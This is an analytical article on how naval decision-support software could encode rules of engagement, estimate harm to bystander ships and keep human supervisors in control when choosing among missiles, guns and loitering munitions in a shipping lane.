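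Cole and colleagues also provide an eleven-step targeting checklist structured like a computer program. Each step is a yes-or-no question whose answer leads to another step or to the words "do not attack". Software could easily check whether a target is on a no-strike list. It could not judge whether destroying the target would offer a definite military advantage, which is also a yes-or-no question, but it could make sure that somebody had answered it.

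### Hard limits and penalties

A designer can build a rule into the ranking as a hard limit, which removes any option that breaks the rule, or as a penalty, which only worsens that option's score. A large enough advantage elsewhere can outweigh a penalty.

In the earlier example with two weapons and two targets, the best plan sent weapon B at the larger threat and weapon A at the smaller, leaving an expected threat of 5.4. The reverse pairing left 6.2. Suppose a rule forbids firing weapon A at the smaller threat because the shot would cross a lane full of merchant ships. Under a hard limit, the software recommends the reverse pairing. If breaking the rule instead adds a penalty of 1 point, the forbidden plan scores 6.4, so both designs give the same recommendation in this test.

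Then the smaller threat turns towards a tanker, and its value rises from 6 to 12. The scores become

Permitted plan: 10 × 0.2 + 12 × 0.7 = 10.4

Forbidden plan: 10 × 0.3 + 12 × 0.4 + 1 = 8.8

Lower is better, so the software now recommends the forbidden shot. If $V$ is the value of the smaller threat and $\lambda$ is the penalty, the forbidden plan wins when

$$3 + 0.4V + \lambda < 2 + 0.7V, \quad \text{or} \quad V > \frac{1+\lambda}{0.3}$$

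This happens once the value passes about 6.7 with a penalty of 1, or 20 with a penalty of 5. A penalty acts as a hard limit only if it is larger than any gain the forbidden plan could bring. The possible gain grows with the number and value of the contacts, so a penalty large enough for two contacts may be too small for twenty.

Hard limits enforce mistakes as strictly as they enforce correct rules. If a chart shows the lane a mile too wide, the software will remove lawful options and the supervisor may never know. The software should therefore list the options it removed and the rule responsible for each. Prohibitions should normally be hard limits, while penalties suit preferences that a commander wants a large enough benefit to override, such as saving long-range missiles for later.

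### Checking before ranking, after ranking and at release

If the software checks the rules before ranking, it wastes no time ranking forbidden plans, and the supervisor sees only permitted ones. However, the supervisor doesn't see how much the rules increase the remaining threat. In the example, the lane rule raises the expected remaining threat from 5.4 to 6.2. A captain could use that figure in a request to change the rule, because the request must explain what will happen if headquarters refuses it.

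Software that checks the rules after ranking can show how much more threat remains because of the limit, but it must then solve the problem again with the limit in place. If it only deletes the forbidden shot from the finished plan, weapon B's shot at the larger threat is the only one left. That leaves 3 + 6 = 9 points of threat, while a permitted plan would have left 6.2.

At weapon release, the software can take account of changes since the ranking, such as a ferry entering the area or a commander withdrawing a permission. Johnson and colleagues put their rule check at this point. This last check is valuable, but it can only block the shot, and there may be no time to find another. If it relies on the same label as the ranking, it will also allow a shot at the same mislabelled airliner. The software should probably check the rules at all three points, and at least some of the evidence for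 the last check should come from a different source.

### Aegis crews decide in advance

Aegis crews already write conditions for automatic responses, called doctrine statements. Each statement describes a kind of track, for example by its speed, altitude, direction and identity label, and sets how the system responds to matching tracks. ARI describes Aegis as running on ordinary if-then code. The American specification for ship manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, also describes crews manually entering doctrine to select and adjust a combat system's automatic reactions. It requires manuals to explain the system's capabilities and limitations to help crews write their own doctrine.

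Crews also choose how much of the response is automatic. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes four settings. In manual mode, people carry out the engagement themselves. In semi-automatic mode, the system prepares the shot and a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the preparation, but a person must still act before anything launches. Only in Auto-Special does the system fire on any track that meets the preset conditions unless a person stops it. A crew can use different settings for different threats.

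A separate key controls the Fire Inhibit Switch. With the key turned to red, the ship can't launch. Scharre explains that operators can cut power to the launch system in hardware, so stopping a launch doesn't depend on the software that proposed it. With the key at red, crews can also test their doctrine statements to see how the system would react, without the risk of firing.

A captain who approves a doctrine statement for Auto-Special is deciding about contacts that nobody has seen yet. This is still human judgment, and it has advantages over judgment in the moment because the captain can consult charts, lawyers and intelligence officers, and can test the statement on recorded traffic. A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon, and should define human judgment across the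 whole engagement process. *Machines Under Command*, an opinion article in The American Mind, compares autonomous weapons with the "weapons free" order that commanders already give to human crews. On this view, the commander who gives that order is responsible for the consequences, whether people or machines fire.

The comparison works for responsibility but less well for behaviour. A human crew under a "weapons free" order can still notice something odd and hold fire, whereas a doctrine statement covers only what its author foresaw. If our frigate's crew writes one for fast, low contacts heading towards the convoy, a coastguard aircraft with engine trouble could fit it while looking for somewhere to ditch. Scharre adds that a machine repeats its mistake, and so does every other machine of the same type. Doctrine statements are therefore safest for contacts that could not be mistaken for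 ordinary traffic, such as a supersonic missile just above the waves, and riskiest where ordinary traffic can meet the same conditions.

A cautious setting can also lead to deaths. In a fictional scenario in *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019) places the destroyer USS Nitze near a Chinese-held reef with its firing key off and Aegis set to require an operator's permission, which Montgomery calls standard practice in peacetime. Supersonic missiles hit the ship within five seconds of the alarm. Montgomery uses the story to argue that policymakers assume crews have more time than they do. Montgomery also warns that an accidental launch there could start a wider conflict, which the same cautious settings would help prevent. The captain has to weigh both dangers when choosing the mode, usually before knowing which one the ship will face.

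### The ethical governor

In his 2007 technical report *Governing Lethal Behavior*, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a more general way to make a weapon follow its rules. His "ethical governor," named after the device that keeps a steam engine within a safe speed, sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out.

The governor turns sensor information into logical statements and checks the proposed attack against a list of constraints, made up of prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement and obligations from the mission. It permits an attack only if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation calls for it, so the weapon holds fire when no constraint applies. If the attack passes, the governor looks for the combination of weapon, aim and release position that harms the fewest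 civilians, and it blocks the attack if the harm would still be too great for the target's importance. An operator can override the result and takes responsibility for doing so.

Arkin and colleagues later built a prototype of the governor and ran it in simulation. One test followed a real case from 2006, in which American forces in Afghanistan held fire on Taliban fighters who had gathered at a funeral. The governor blocked the simulated attack because the fighters were in a cemetery, where attacks were prohibited. The logic worked, but the simulation supplied the fact that the site was a cemetery, so it didn't test whether a drone could recognise a funeral in an unmarked field.

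Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, objected mainly on this point. He argued that no available sensor could reliably tell a civilian from a fighter, and that no program could weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. Arkin replied that soldiers also fail at these tasks, sometimes out of fear or revenge, and that a robot needs only to do better than they do, perhaps in a few narrow situations. This is a fair standard for deciding whether to use a machine, but it doesn't give the program the information it lacks. Identifying targets is easier for a warship than on a village street, because a missile in open sky is easy to tell from a civilian. Much of Sharkey's objection still applies in a crowded strait.

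If a supervisor can override every refusal, the governor isn't a hard limit. A crewed ship probably needs the override anyway, with a record of who used it and why, because an error in the governor's map could otherwise stop the ship from defending itself.

### Writing rules in formal logic

Deontic logic, which philosophers developed in the 1950s, has symbols for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. In its standard form, an action is permitted whenever it isn't forbidden:

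$$P(a) \leftrightarrow \neg F(a)$$

Under rules of engagement, an action that no rule mentions may be unauthorised, so software often can't treat every action that isn't forbidden as permitted. A formal version of the rules needs explicit permissions as well as prohibitions.

Exceptions are harder to encode. In the Sanremo handbook, permission to use deadly force includes permission for all lesser force. If a ship has that permission and also has rule 23A, which bans warning shots, a simple program would conclude that warning shots are both permitted and forbidden. Defeasible logic, which lets one rule override another, avoids the contradiction by ranking the rules, usually with the specific rule above the general one. A person has to approve that ranking because it can change what the ship may do.

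Researchers have built software that applies ethical rules written in logic. In 2016 Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues tested such software for an unmanned aircraft using model checking, an automated search through everything a program could do. They proved that the software chose the least unethical option under a given ranking of principles. The proof covered only the choice the program would make based on the information it had. If the program misidentified an airliner as a fighter, it could choose the wrong action and the proof would still hold.

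In 2017 Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord formalised the doctrine of double effect, a principle from moral philosophy that allows harm as a side effect under certain conditions, but not as a means to a good end. Their program could prove whether an action met the conditions, including whether the good sufficiently outweighed the harm. But people had to assign the values for good and harm, and assigning them is the hardest part of a proportionality judgment.

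*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) leaves that judgment to people. In its design for Brazil's armed forces, AI agents justify each recommendation with links to the data behind it, so that an officer can compare it with the rules in force. A person must approve any action that affects a weapon. The design is only a concept, and it gives up the speed of an automatic check. Formal logic may be most useful before a patrol, when it can find gaps and contradictions in the rules while there is still time to ask headquarters to clarify them.

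### One rule, worked through

Suppose the frigate's orders say: no attack in a traffic lane without positive identification, except in self-defence. The software can write this as

$$\text{Forbidden} \leftrightarrow L \land \neg I \land \neg S$$

$L$ means that the target is in the lane, $I$ means that the crew has positive identification, and $S$ means that self-defence applies. The symbol $\land$ means "and". The rule forbids only one of the eight possible combinations of yes and no.

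For $L$, the software needs the lane's current boundary, the contact's position and the likely error in that position. It also needs answers to two questions about the order before the patrol. The first is whether a lane on a sea chart includes the air above it, which matters because our silent contact is an aircraft. The second is whether the rule also covers a weapon that crosses the lane on its way to a target outside. If the position is too uncertain to tell which side of the boundary the contact is on, the cautious choice is to treat it as inside.

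For $I$, the software counts the signs that the rules require, and it must also record which identity they indicate. If the program sets $I$ to "yes" whenever the contact has been identified, a confirmed passenger ferry will pass the test. A correct "yes" means only that this rule doesn't forbid an attack, and the ship still needs separate permission to fire.

A person needs to set $S$. The software could set it automatically when a contact is silent, descending and getting closer, but an airliner in trouble might meet all three conditions, and the exception would remove the protection the rule was meant to give. A safer design lets the supervisor declare self-defence against one contact for a short time, and records the decision. The captain can make the judgment beforehand, in a narrow doctrine statement, for a missile that would leave no time for this.

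In our case, the contact is above the lane, in airspace the order covers. The crew has only one of the two required signs, and nobody has declared self-defence. $L$ is true while $I$ and $S$ are false, so the software removes every option to attack and keeps the radio warning, further tracking and holding fire. If the aircraft then dives towards a tanker, the supervisor may conclude that it shows hostile intent. But "self-defence" might not cover the tanker. Cole and colleagues put the defence of people outside the force in a separate series of rules, so the frigate may need another rule before it can use force to protect the convoy. The program can't determine whether $S$ includes such cases, so the drafters have to specify this.

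### Outdated and conflicting rules

Suppose the authorities move the traffic lane two miles north because of a mine, and nobody updates the ship's software. The program still restricts attacks in the old lane, which is now empty, and offers attacks on unidentified contacts in the new one. Nothing on the screen looks wrong, because every check passes. Outdated limits can also endanger the convoy by being too strict. If headquarters has authorised the frigate to defend the merchant ships but the software still has yesterday's list, it will remove options the crew needs.

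In 2012 an incomplete software update caused a new automated system at the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than a thousand faulty orders a second, which in Scharre's account bankrupted the firm within 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight had failed to install the new code on one of eight servers, where old code started running again. A warship's rules could also exist in several places, such as the planning software, the doctrine statements and the check at release, and the crew has to update all of them together.

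The orders themselves can also contain errors. In the Sanremo handbook's sample message authorising new rules, the introduction names rule 20C, but the message then grants rule 20D. Rule 20C permits deadly force to accomplish the mission, while 20D permits it to counter force used to interfere with the mission. The sample message meant to implement the change also has the wrong message type in its subject line. An officer would probably notice both errors. A program that took rule numbers from the introduction could load the wrong rule, and one that sorted messages by subject line could miss the change.

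Choosing the stricter of two conflicting rules is often sensible, but it can fail in self-defence. An American captain who followed a ban on firing in the lane while under attack, because it seemed stricter, could breach the duty of unit self-defence in the standing rules of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Multinational forces add to the difficulty. Cole and colleagues give a sample table in which one country may carry out an opposed boarding only if the threat of resistance is low. Software can display that condition, but someone has to judge whether the threat is low.

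Much of the remedy is ordinary record-keeping. Each encoded rule should include the number of the message it came from, the commander who approved it and the time it expires. Braga and colleagues also want software to accept instructions only from authenticated sources in the chain of command and to log those instructions, which would make rule changes harder to forge. Since every new message contains the full list of rules, the software can compare that list with the rules already loaded and show an officer any differences.

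Designers must still decide what the software does when a rule expires and no replacement arrives. Removing all weapon options could leave the ship defenceless, while continuing automatically could mean firing under a rule that no longer applies. The safer default is probably approval mode with a clear on-screen warning, because the supervisor can then ask headquarters about the rule and still respond to an attack.

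## When would the system prefer a loitering munition in a busy shipping lane?

After applying the rules of engagement, the software can still rank a weapon with a lower chance of success first because it endangers fewer bystanders. This is most likely to happen with a loitering munition, an armed drone that can wait over an area before striking and that the crew can often call off. The software should prefer it when the target is slow, other ships are close, the commander cares a great deal about not harming them, and the radio link to the drone is dependable. If any of these conditions isn't met, the recommendation may change.

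Suppose our frigate, still escorting merchant ships through the strait, is now tracking a small boat that has slowed in the traffic lane and is dropping objects over the side. The crew has enough evidence to identify the boat as an enemy minelayer, and headquarters has authorised an attack. The frigate could use a missile, a gun or a loitering munition.

### What waiting gains and what it risks

A loitering munition usually carries a smaller warhead than an anti-ship missile, so it does less damage to anything near the target. It also gives the operator time to check the target. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, describe how this works on the Harop, an Israeli model. The operator chooses the area where the drone waits, can move it elsewhere, inspects the target through its camera before approving the strike, and can abandon the attack if the situation changes.

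Some missiles also give the operator some control after launch. The Israeli company Rafael makes a ship-launched missile, Sea Breaker, that an operator can abort or redirect in flight, according to Egozi in *AI-Enhanced Sea Breaker Missile Brings Autonomous Precision Strike to GNSS-Denied Seas*. The software should therefore score each weapon on what it can do rather than on its label, because a loitering munition won't necessarily do less harm and an operator can still call off some missiles after launch.

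An operator needs a working radio link to call off the drone. If jamming or a fault cuts the link, the drone does what its designers programmed it to do, which might be to fly away, crash into empty water or continue the attack.

The extra time is also wasted if the crew has misidentified the boat. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, point out that a precise weapon does nothing to protect civilians whom the attackers have mistaken for a military target. On a small screen, a man lowering a fishing net may look much like one lowering a mine, so watching longer through a camera helps only if the operator is still willing to doubt the boat's classification.

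A ferry at 20 knots covers about 600 metres a minute, so water that was empty at launch may have a ferry in it ten minutes later, while the munition loiters. Waiting can also give a ferry time to get clear, which is the best argument for a loitering munition, provided that somebody keeps checking for traffic.

Against an incoming missile, a loitering munition would arrive far too late, so a time limit should exclude it.

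### The three weapons compared

The figures below are invented. Each weapon has a probability of stopping the minelayer and a probability of harming a bystander ship, and its score is

$$\text{score} = \text{success} - w \times \text{harm}$$

The weight $w$ is the number of failed attacks that the commander considers as bad as one harmed bystander ship.

| Weapon | Success | Harm | Score at w = 2 | Score at w = 5 | Score at w = 10 |
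|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Gun | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Loitering munition | 0.70 | 0.005 | 0.69 | 0.675 | 0.65 |

The missile and the loitering munition tie when

$$0.90 - 0.04w = 0.70 - 0.005w, \quad \text{so} \quad w = \frac{0.20}{0.035} \approx 5.7$$

Over a thousand such encounters, the missile would stop 200 more minelayers than the loitering munition but harm 35 more bystander ships. A commander who considers harming one bystander ship as bad as letting 5.7 minelayers through should therefore be indifferent between the two weapons. The loitering munition is the better choice if the commander gives harm to bystander ships more weight than this, and the missile is better if the commander gives it less.

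The gun never has the top score, because it overtakes the missile only when $w$ exceeds 7.5, and the loitering munition already outscores the gun once $w$ exceeds 3.3. Yet the gun is a reasonable compromise, because no other weapon beats it on both success and harm. If the rules capped harm at 0.03, the missile would be excluded, and the system would recommend the gun to a commander who set a low $w$. Without a cap, a screen that showed only the top-scoring weapon would never show the gun, whatever weight the commander chose.

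If the rules set a hard limit of 0.01 on the probability of harming a bystander ship, the missile and the gun fail and only the loitering munition passes. The weight then hardly matters, and the recommendation depends almost entirely on whether the munition's estimated probability of 0.005 is believable.

It was a figure for a drone with a working link. Suppose the link fails with probability 0.2, and the probability of harm is 0.05 when it does. The expected harm is then

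$$0.8 \times 0.005 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.004 + 0.010 = 0.014$$

This is above the limit. No weapon passes, and the correct output is to hold fire.

Without the hard limit, the system would still recommend shooting under most commanders' weights. Holding fire scores zero because it has no chance of success and involves no harm from the ship's own weapons. Even with the extra harm, the loitering munition scores above zero until $w$ reaches 50, assuming its chance of success stays at 0.70. The link failure also gives the gun a narrow lead for the first time, when $w$ is between 7.5 and about 8.3, so a new estimate for one weapon can make a different weapon score highest.

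The average of 0.014 combines two very different cases. With the link up, the loitering munition is by far the safest of the three weapons for bystanders. With the link down, its figure rises to 0.05, and it is more dangerous than the missile. If the enemy is already jamming the frigate's radios, the average is the wrong number to use. Whoever writes the limit has to specify whether it applies to the average or to the worst case that the crew should plan for. This matters because the munition would exceed a worst-case limit of 0.01 however rarely the link broke.

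### What the supervisor needs on the screen

"Hold fire" can mean that holding fire is the best choice, or that the rules have removed every other option. In our example the rules have removed the others, so the list of removed options should give their figures (0.04, 0.02 and 0.014, against a limit of 0.01). These show that the loitering munition narrowly exceeded the limit, while the missile was well over it.

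The supervisor then needs to know that the narrow failure depends on $q$, the probability of losing the link. The expected harm is $0.005 + 0.045q$, which stays within the limit as long as $q$ is no more than about 0.11, so the recommendation depends on whether the link fails one time in five or one time in ten. Somebody may have measured that figure this morning, or an engineer may have entered it as a default two years ago. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) requires analysts to tell a commander about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind any measures meant to reduce harm to civilians, including how good the underlying information is. The same requirement would suit the supervisor's display on a frigate.

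The harm column counts only damage from the frigate's own weapons, so holding fire looks harmless to civilians even while the boat lays mines in front of a tanker. The screen should show that danger separately. The supervisor could then stop the convoy, warn other ships, or ask headquarters to reconsider the limit. The limit may no longer apply in self-defence, so the supervisor should see how the ranking would change before declaring it.

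If the crew launches a loitering munition, the recommendation goes out of date while the drone is in the air. The supervisor needs to see how old the harm estimate is, whether the link is working, what the drone will do if the link fails, and the last moment the attack can be called off. An "abort" button that stays lit after that moment would be worse than no button, because the supervisor could believe the attack can still be stopped.

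### How militaries estimate collateral harm

In practice, military planners estimate harm with a procedure developed largely for bombing targets on land. The French armed forces' doctrine centre (CICDE, 2014) describes its version as an aid to decisions rather than a restrictive framework, and cites the growth of urban fighting as one reason for needing it.

The American manual starts with five questions. Has the force positively identified the target? Are civilians or protected objects within the weapon's reach? Could another weapon or method of attack reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many casualties would the attack cause? Would that harm be excessive, or does a more senior commander need to decide?

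To answer them, an analyst draws a circle around the target. Its radius depends on the warhead's effects and on likely errors in locating and hitting the target. If nothing civilian is inside the circle, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next of five levels, where tighter restrictions on the attack usually allow a smaller circle. The last level estimates casualties, partly from tables of how many people a type of building normally holds. In the 2015 text, the analyst compares that number with a cut-off set under the rules of engagement. If the estimate is higher, the decision goes up the chain of command.

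The US removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that such figures are critical because they make people discuss what level of civilian casualties is acceptable. The same argument supports putting a visible number, such as our 0.01, into a ship's software, because somebody has to choose and defend it.

This procedure fits a shipping lane badly, mainly because it works best when bystanders stay in one place. The manual leaves out passing civilians, such as drivers and pedestrians, if analysts can't predict their presence with reasonable certainty. Nearly everyone in a shipping lane is passing through, and analysts have to find a ferry again every few minutes rather than map it months in advance as they can a hospital.

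Newer software for land targets has a similar bias. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool from the data company Palantir that searches within a chosen distance of a target for schools, hospitals and other sites on stored lists. The main list can be out of date even for buildings, and a ship would need a live one. Many merchant ships broadcast their positions by radio, and Airwars' *Tracking and researching attacks at sea in the US, Israel, Iran war* (2026) puts the accuracy at roughly 10 metres when nobody is interfering with the signal. But small fishing boats, the bystanders a crew is most likely to mistake for a hostile boat, often carry no such transmitter.

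The manual covers moving targets. An analyst can draw circles around the civilian objects near the target's expected route and treat a hit inside any of them as high risk. The analyst must allow for the weapon's flight time, any delay between clearance and launch, and the target's manoeuvres. This is harder in a shipping lane than on a road lined with houses, because the civilian objects and their circles also move, and they have longer to move while a munition loiters.

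Several other assumptions cause trouble at sea:

- The manual assumes that weapons work as designed. On that assumption the loitering munition in our example keeps its harm figure of 0.005 and passes the limit, although with a realistic link it would fail.
- It leaves out secondary explosions because analysts can't predict them consistently. A boat full of mines could cause a very large one.
- Its data on weapon effects assume rolling ground and soft soil, and it warns that flat, open ground can make the danger area much larger. The sea has even less to stop a fragment.
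- It requires no estimate for many guns that fire directly at a visible target. A program comparing a ship's gun with a loitering munition might therefore have an official harm figure for only one of them.

The law also differs between land and sea. Kraska (2025), in *Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea in the New Era*, explains that the proportionality test at sea counts civilians near a targeted warship but not those aboard it, so software borrowed from a land headquarters could count the wrong people.

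When time is short, the American system allows a field estimate, normally a spoken judgement by the aircrew or an observer near the target. The manual calls this a degraded mode with increased risk. A frigate's crew with a minelayer in sight would probably be working in a similar mode.

Better software could help. Lewis and Ilachinski propose one alert for when someone new appears near a target and another for when recent images differ from those behind the original estimate. Both would suit a drone that is already circling with a camera. In 2022 they saw no military seeking equipment to reduce civilian harm. By June 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Palantir was demonstrating AI that looks for civilians moving through a target area, with a trained officer confirming or rejecting each detection. The magazine also quotes David Deptula, a retired American general, who considers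 such tools useful in a campaign like Afghanistan but inapplicable to a war with China, with thousands of targets a day. An anonymous defence official replied that speed and jamming would put civilians at greater risk in such a war. The official has the better argument for our frigate, because merchant ships remain in a strait even when the number of targets rises.

### Makers' claims and the Royal Holloway study

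Manufacturers present these weapons as a way to spare civilians. Company sources told Egozi that Sea Breaker's AI can tell gunboats from similar-looking commercial vessels in crowded coastal waters. An official told the website Warrior Maven that the American company AeroVironment is adapting its Switchblade loitering munition for use at sea, according to *CENTCOM Debuts One-Way Attack Sea Drone Against Iranian Targets* (Siegel, 2026). The website adds that future versions are meant to work with uncrewed boats against swarms of small craft. Neither article gives a rate of mistaken identifications, which a commander would most want to know before using such a weapon among fishing boats.

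Ingvild Bode, of the University of Southern Denmark, and Tom Watts, of Royal Holloway, University of London, compared such claims with other public information. They catalogued 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 countries had acquired, and studied their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Manufacturers advertise most of the weapons as requiring a person to approve each strike and allowing that person to call it off.

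Bode and Watts question how effective this control is in practice. Crews can launch many of these weapons without knowing exactly where or when they will strike. The larger the search area and the longer the wait, the harder it is to predict at launch what will be in front of the weapon when it attacks. So the waiting time that lets an operator take a second look also weakens the judgement behind the launch. Approval could become, in their words, "more nominal than meaningful" if the operator merely confirms what the sensors have found.

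Loitering munitions vary widely, even among those made by one company, Israel Aerospace Industries. The Harop sends video to an operator who approves the strike. The older Harpy searches an area for radar signals and can attack the source of a matching one without human approval. A combat management system that stored both as "loitering munition, can be recalled" would treat the Harpy as subject to human checks that might never happen.

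The study acknowledges its limits. Public sources seldom reveal how crews operate these weapons, or in which mode, so the evidence neither proves nor disproves the makers' claims. The three wars were also fought mostly over land. The worry about long waits applies fully to a shipping lane, where everything moves, but cluttered surroundings are less of a concern because radar can tell ships apart on open water far more easily than a camera can tell people apart in a street.

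Bode and Watts want states to limit how long loitering munitions may operate and over what area, and to keep a person assessing each target in real time. Limits on time and area are easy to put into software. A ship's system could exclude any munition whose search area overlapped a ferry route, or order a munition already in flight to leave when its permitted time ran out, as long as the link worked.

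### The record at sea

On 23 October 2023, an American uncrewed boat fired live weapons at a target boat in the waters around the Arabian Peninsula. *Exercise Digital Talon Advances Unmanned Lethality at Sea* (2023), a statement from NAVCENT, the US Navy's Middle East command, reports that the weapons hit every time and that a human operator ashore made the decisions to engage. Binnie's *US 5th Fleet arms USV with loitering munitions* identifies them as loitering munitions and describes a video in which the camera feed guided one to a stationary floating target.

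The Navy repeated the exercise that November, using the warship USS Indianapolis as a base and command centre. *Littoral Combat Ship, Unmanned Systems Pair Up to Advance Lethality* (Vernier, 2023) reports that the operator ashore still made the decisions. These firings are good evidence that a person can approve a strike from a distance over a working link, but none of the accounts mentions other traffic, jamming or a called-off attack, so they provide no evidence about bystanders.

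Communications links can be unreliable even in peacetime. During an exercise in the Atlantic, drones from the USS Cooperstown helped sink a retired frigate, and staff ashore did most of the coordination. The commander paused most drone flights for a few days because of suspected interference with communications, according to Defense One's *The Navy used drones to sink a retired warship*. This is a reason to treat the link failure in our example as an ordinary event.

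NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy in Middle East Employs Attack Drone at Sea* announced the first launch of a one-way attack drone from an American warship, the USS Santa Barbara, in December 2025. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026. On 12 July, American forces used one-way attack drones in the air and on the water, alongside aircraft and ships, against air defences, coastal radars and small boats. gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz* (2026) reports that three uncrewed Corsair boats struck a maintenance facility at the Bandar Abbas naval base, the first American use of sea drones in combat. These strikes are weak evidence about loitering munitions in shipping traffic, because a one-way attack drone doesn't necessarily wait or accept a recall, and the maintenance facility was a fixed target that couldn't move close to civilian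 vessels.

The strikes on small boats are closer to our example, although no public account attributes them to loitering munitions. On 29 November the US military said one of its aircraft had destroyed an uncrewed Iranian boat trying to lay mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Hours earlier, Iranian state media had reported an American drone strike on a fishing boat with three people aboard. Arab News' *US says it destroyed Iranian sea drone attempting to lay mines* reports that Tehran did not immediately offer evidence connecting the two. Iran's army said two of the men were injured and the owner was missing, according to Shafaq News' *Iran* (2026). The reports may describe different boats, but if the boat was the same, either the Iranian account is false or the Americans attacked fishermen by mistake.

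A similar dispute arose in September. The US military said it had destroyed two small boats that were trying to seize an American drone vessel, while Iranian state media reported an attack on two fishing boats that left several fishermen missing, according to the Associated Press' *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats* (2026). Shafaq News' *US forces destroy Iranian mine-laying drone boat* (2026) reports that on 3 December American aircraft struck another boat, which the military described as an uncrewed minelayer.

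Outsiders will struggle to settle such disputes. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, says that attacks at sea have few witnesses and leave little imagery that could be used to locate them. When it documents events as they happen, it waits 96 hours before presuming a missing seafarer dead. Without a reliable count of bystanders harmed, nobody can check a probability such as 0.005 against actual outcomes.

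A less harmful attack doesn't always require a loitering munition. When a merchant ship, the Pacific Archer, tried to run the American blockade, aircraft hit its stern with precision weapons and disabled its propulsion. The US military said no crew members were injured, according to Arab News. A ranking that compared only weapon types would leave out the aim point, which can matter as much as the choice of weapon.

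Joshua Tallis, an analyst at CNA, told Military Times that there was not yet enough evidence of a meaningful change in how navies use uncrewed boats for attack. The Strait of Hormuz has also been a poor test of a busy lane. Traffic there fell from about 125 large commercial ships a day before the war to single digits by September, according to Outlook India's *IRGC Attacks US Unmanned Vessel In Hormuz; Two Ships Hit*.

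### Does any system in service make this recommendation?

No public evidence shows that any combat management system in service recommends a loitering munition over a missile or gun because it would harm fewer bystanders, though such a function could exist in secret.

The closest public examples do only part of what such a system would do. The American company OptTek built a missile-defence prototype that predicts how likely each weapon is to stop each target and then recommends assignments, according to OptTek's *MDA*. A loitering munition would be too slow to help in missile defence. Media reports cited by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, credit the US military's Maven Smart System, which works at headquarters level, with helping to sustain the fast pace of strikes on Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, wrote in March 2026 that humans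 "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", which leaves open whether software proposes the weapon.

The 2023 firings don't settle the question either. The Navy named only one type of weapon aboard the uncrewed boat, so there was apparently no choice of weapons for software to rank. The operator ashore still had to decide whether and when to fire.

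## What does the human supervisor control, and is there time to judge?

Approving a shot is only one of six ways in which people can control what a frigate's weapons do.

Before the patrol, the captain sets limits, such as the 0.01 cap on harm to bystander ships or the preset conditions for an automatic response. During the watch, an officer chooses the mode. When a recommendation appears, the supervisor approves it in approval mode or has a chance to block it in veto mode. If the weapon accepts a recall, somebody can call off the attack after launch. Afterwards, the crew and its superiors review the records and adjust the settings.

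Limits cover contacts that nobody has seen yet, while approval concerns a contact already on the screen, and the supervisor may have less than a minute to decide. A later review can't change the decision about that target, but it lets people compare hundreds of decisions at once. Braga and colleagues propose two measures suited to such reviews: how often people override the software and how long they take to approve. Neither is enough by itself, because a supervisor who approves everything in two seconds may have excellent software or may have stopped checking. Reviewers also have to find out which recommendations were right.

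### Ten levels of automation

Engineers have compared such arrangements since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. The table gives their ten levels of automation in the simplified form that later researchers use, with examples from our frigate.

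| Level | What the computer does | On the frigate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The crew works out its own options |
| 2 | Offers every option | The screen lists every weapon in range |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows a short ranked list |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows only the top-scoring weapon |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if a human approves | Approval mode |
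| 6 | Acts unless a human vetoes within a set time | Veto mode |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The software fires and reports the shot |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | The crew has to look up the shot in a log |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the human | The software reports only some shots |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | A munition attacks and accepts no recall |

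Approval mode and veto mode are adjacent levels on this scale, but if the supervisor does nothing, the system holds fire in approval mode and fires in veto mode. The scale also leaves out how long the supervisor has to decide. A system that allows ten minutes for a veto and one that allows two seconds both count as level 6, although two seconds is too short for anyone to judge a recommendation.

A single number for the level of automation also leaves out how much the software has done before the list appears. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

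On our frigate, automation is high in every stage except the choice of action. Switching from approval to veto mode changes only that stage. In either mode, the supervisor judges a picture that software has largely assembled. If the filter has removed an echo, the supervisor can't use it as a reason to reject a recommendation. Parasuraman and colleagues accept a high level of automation for a risky decision mainly when a person would have no time to respond.

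The US Navy's Fighting Instructions of February 2026 include Delegated Autonomy Levels, which describe how much headquarters has delegated to a unit. They define "what a unit manned or unmanned can do independently", as Admiral Caudle put it in Military Times. The level depends partly on how well the unit can sense its surroundings, work out what matters and act without waiting for higher headquarters. A crewed destroyer could therefore have a high level while its captain personally approves every shot, and an uncrewed boat with the same level might have no person in a position to approve anything. Somebody still has to decide how much the unit delegates to its software.

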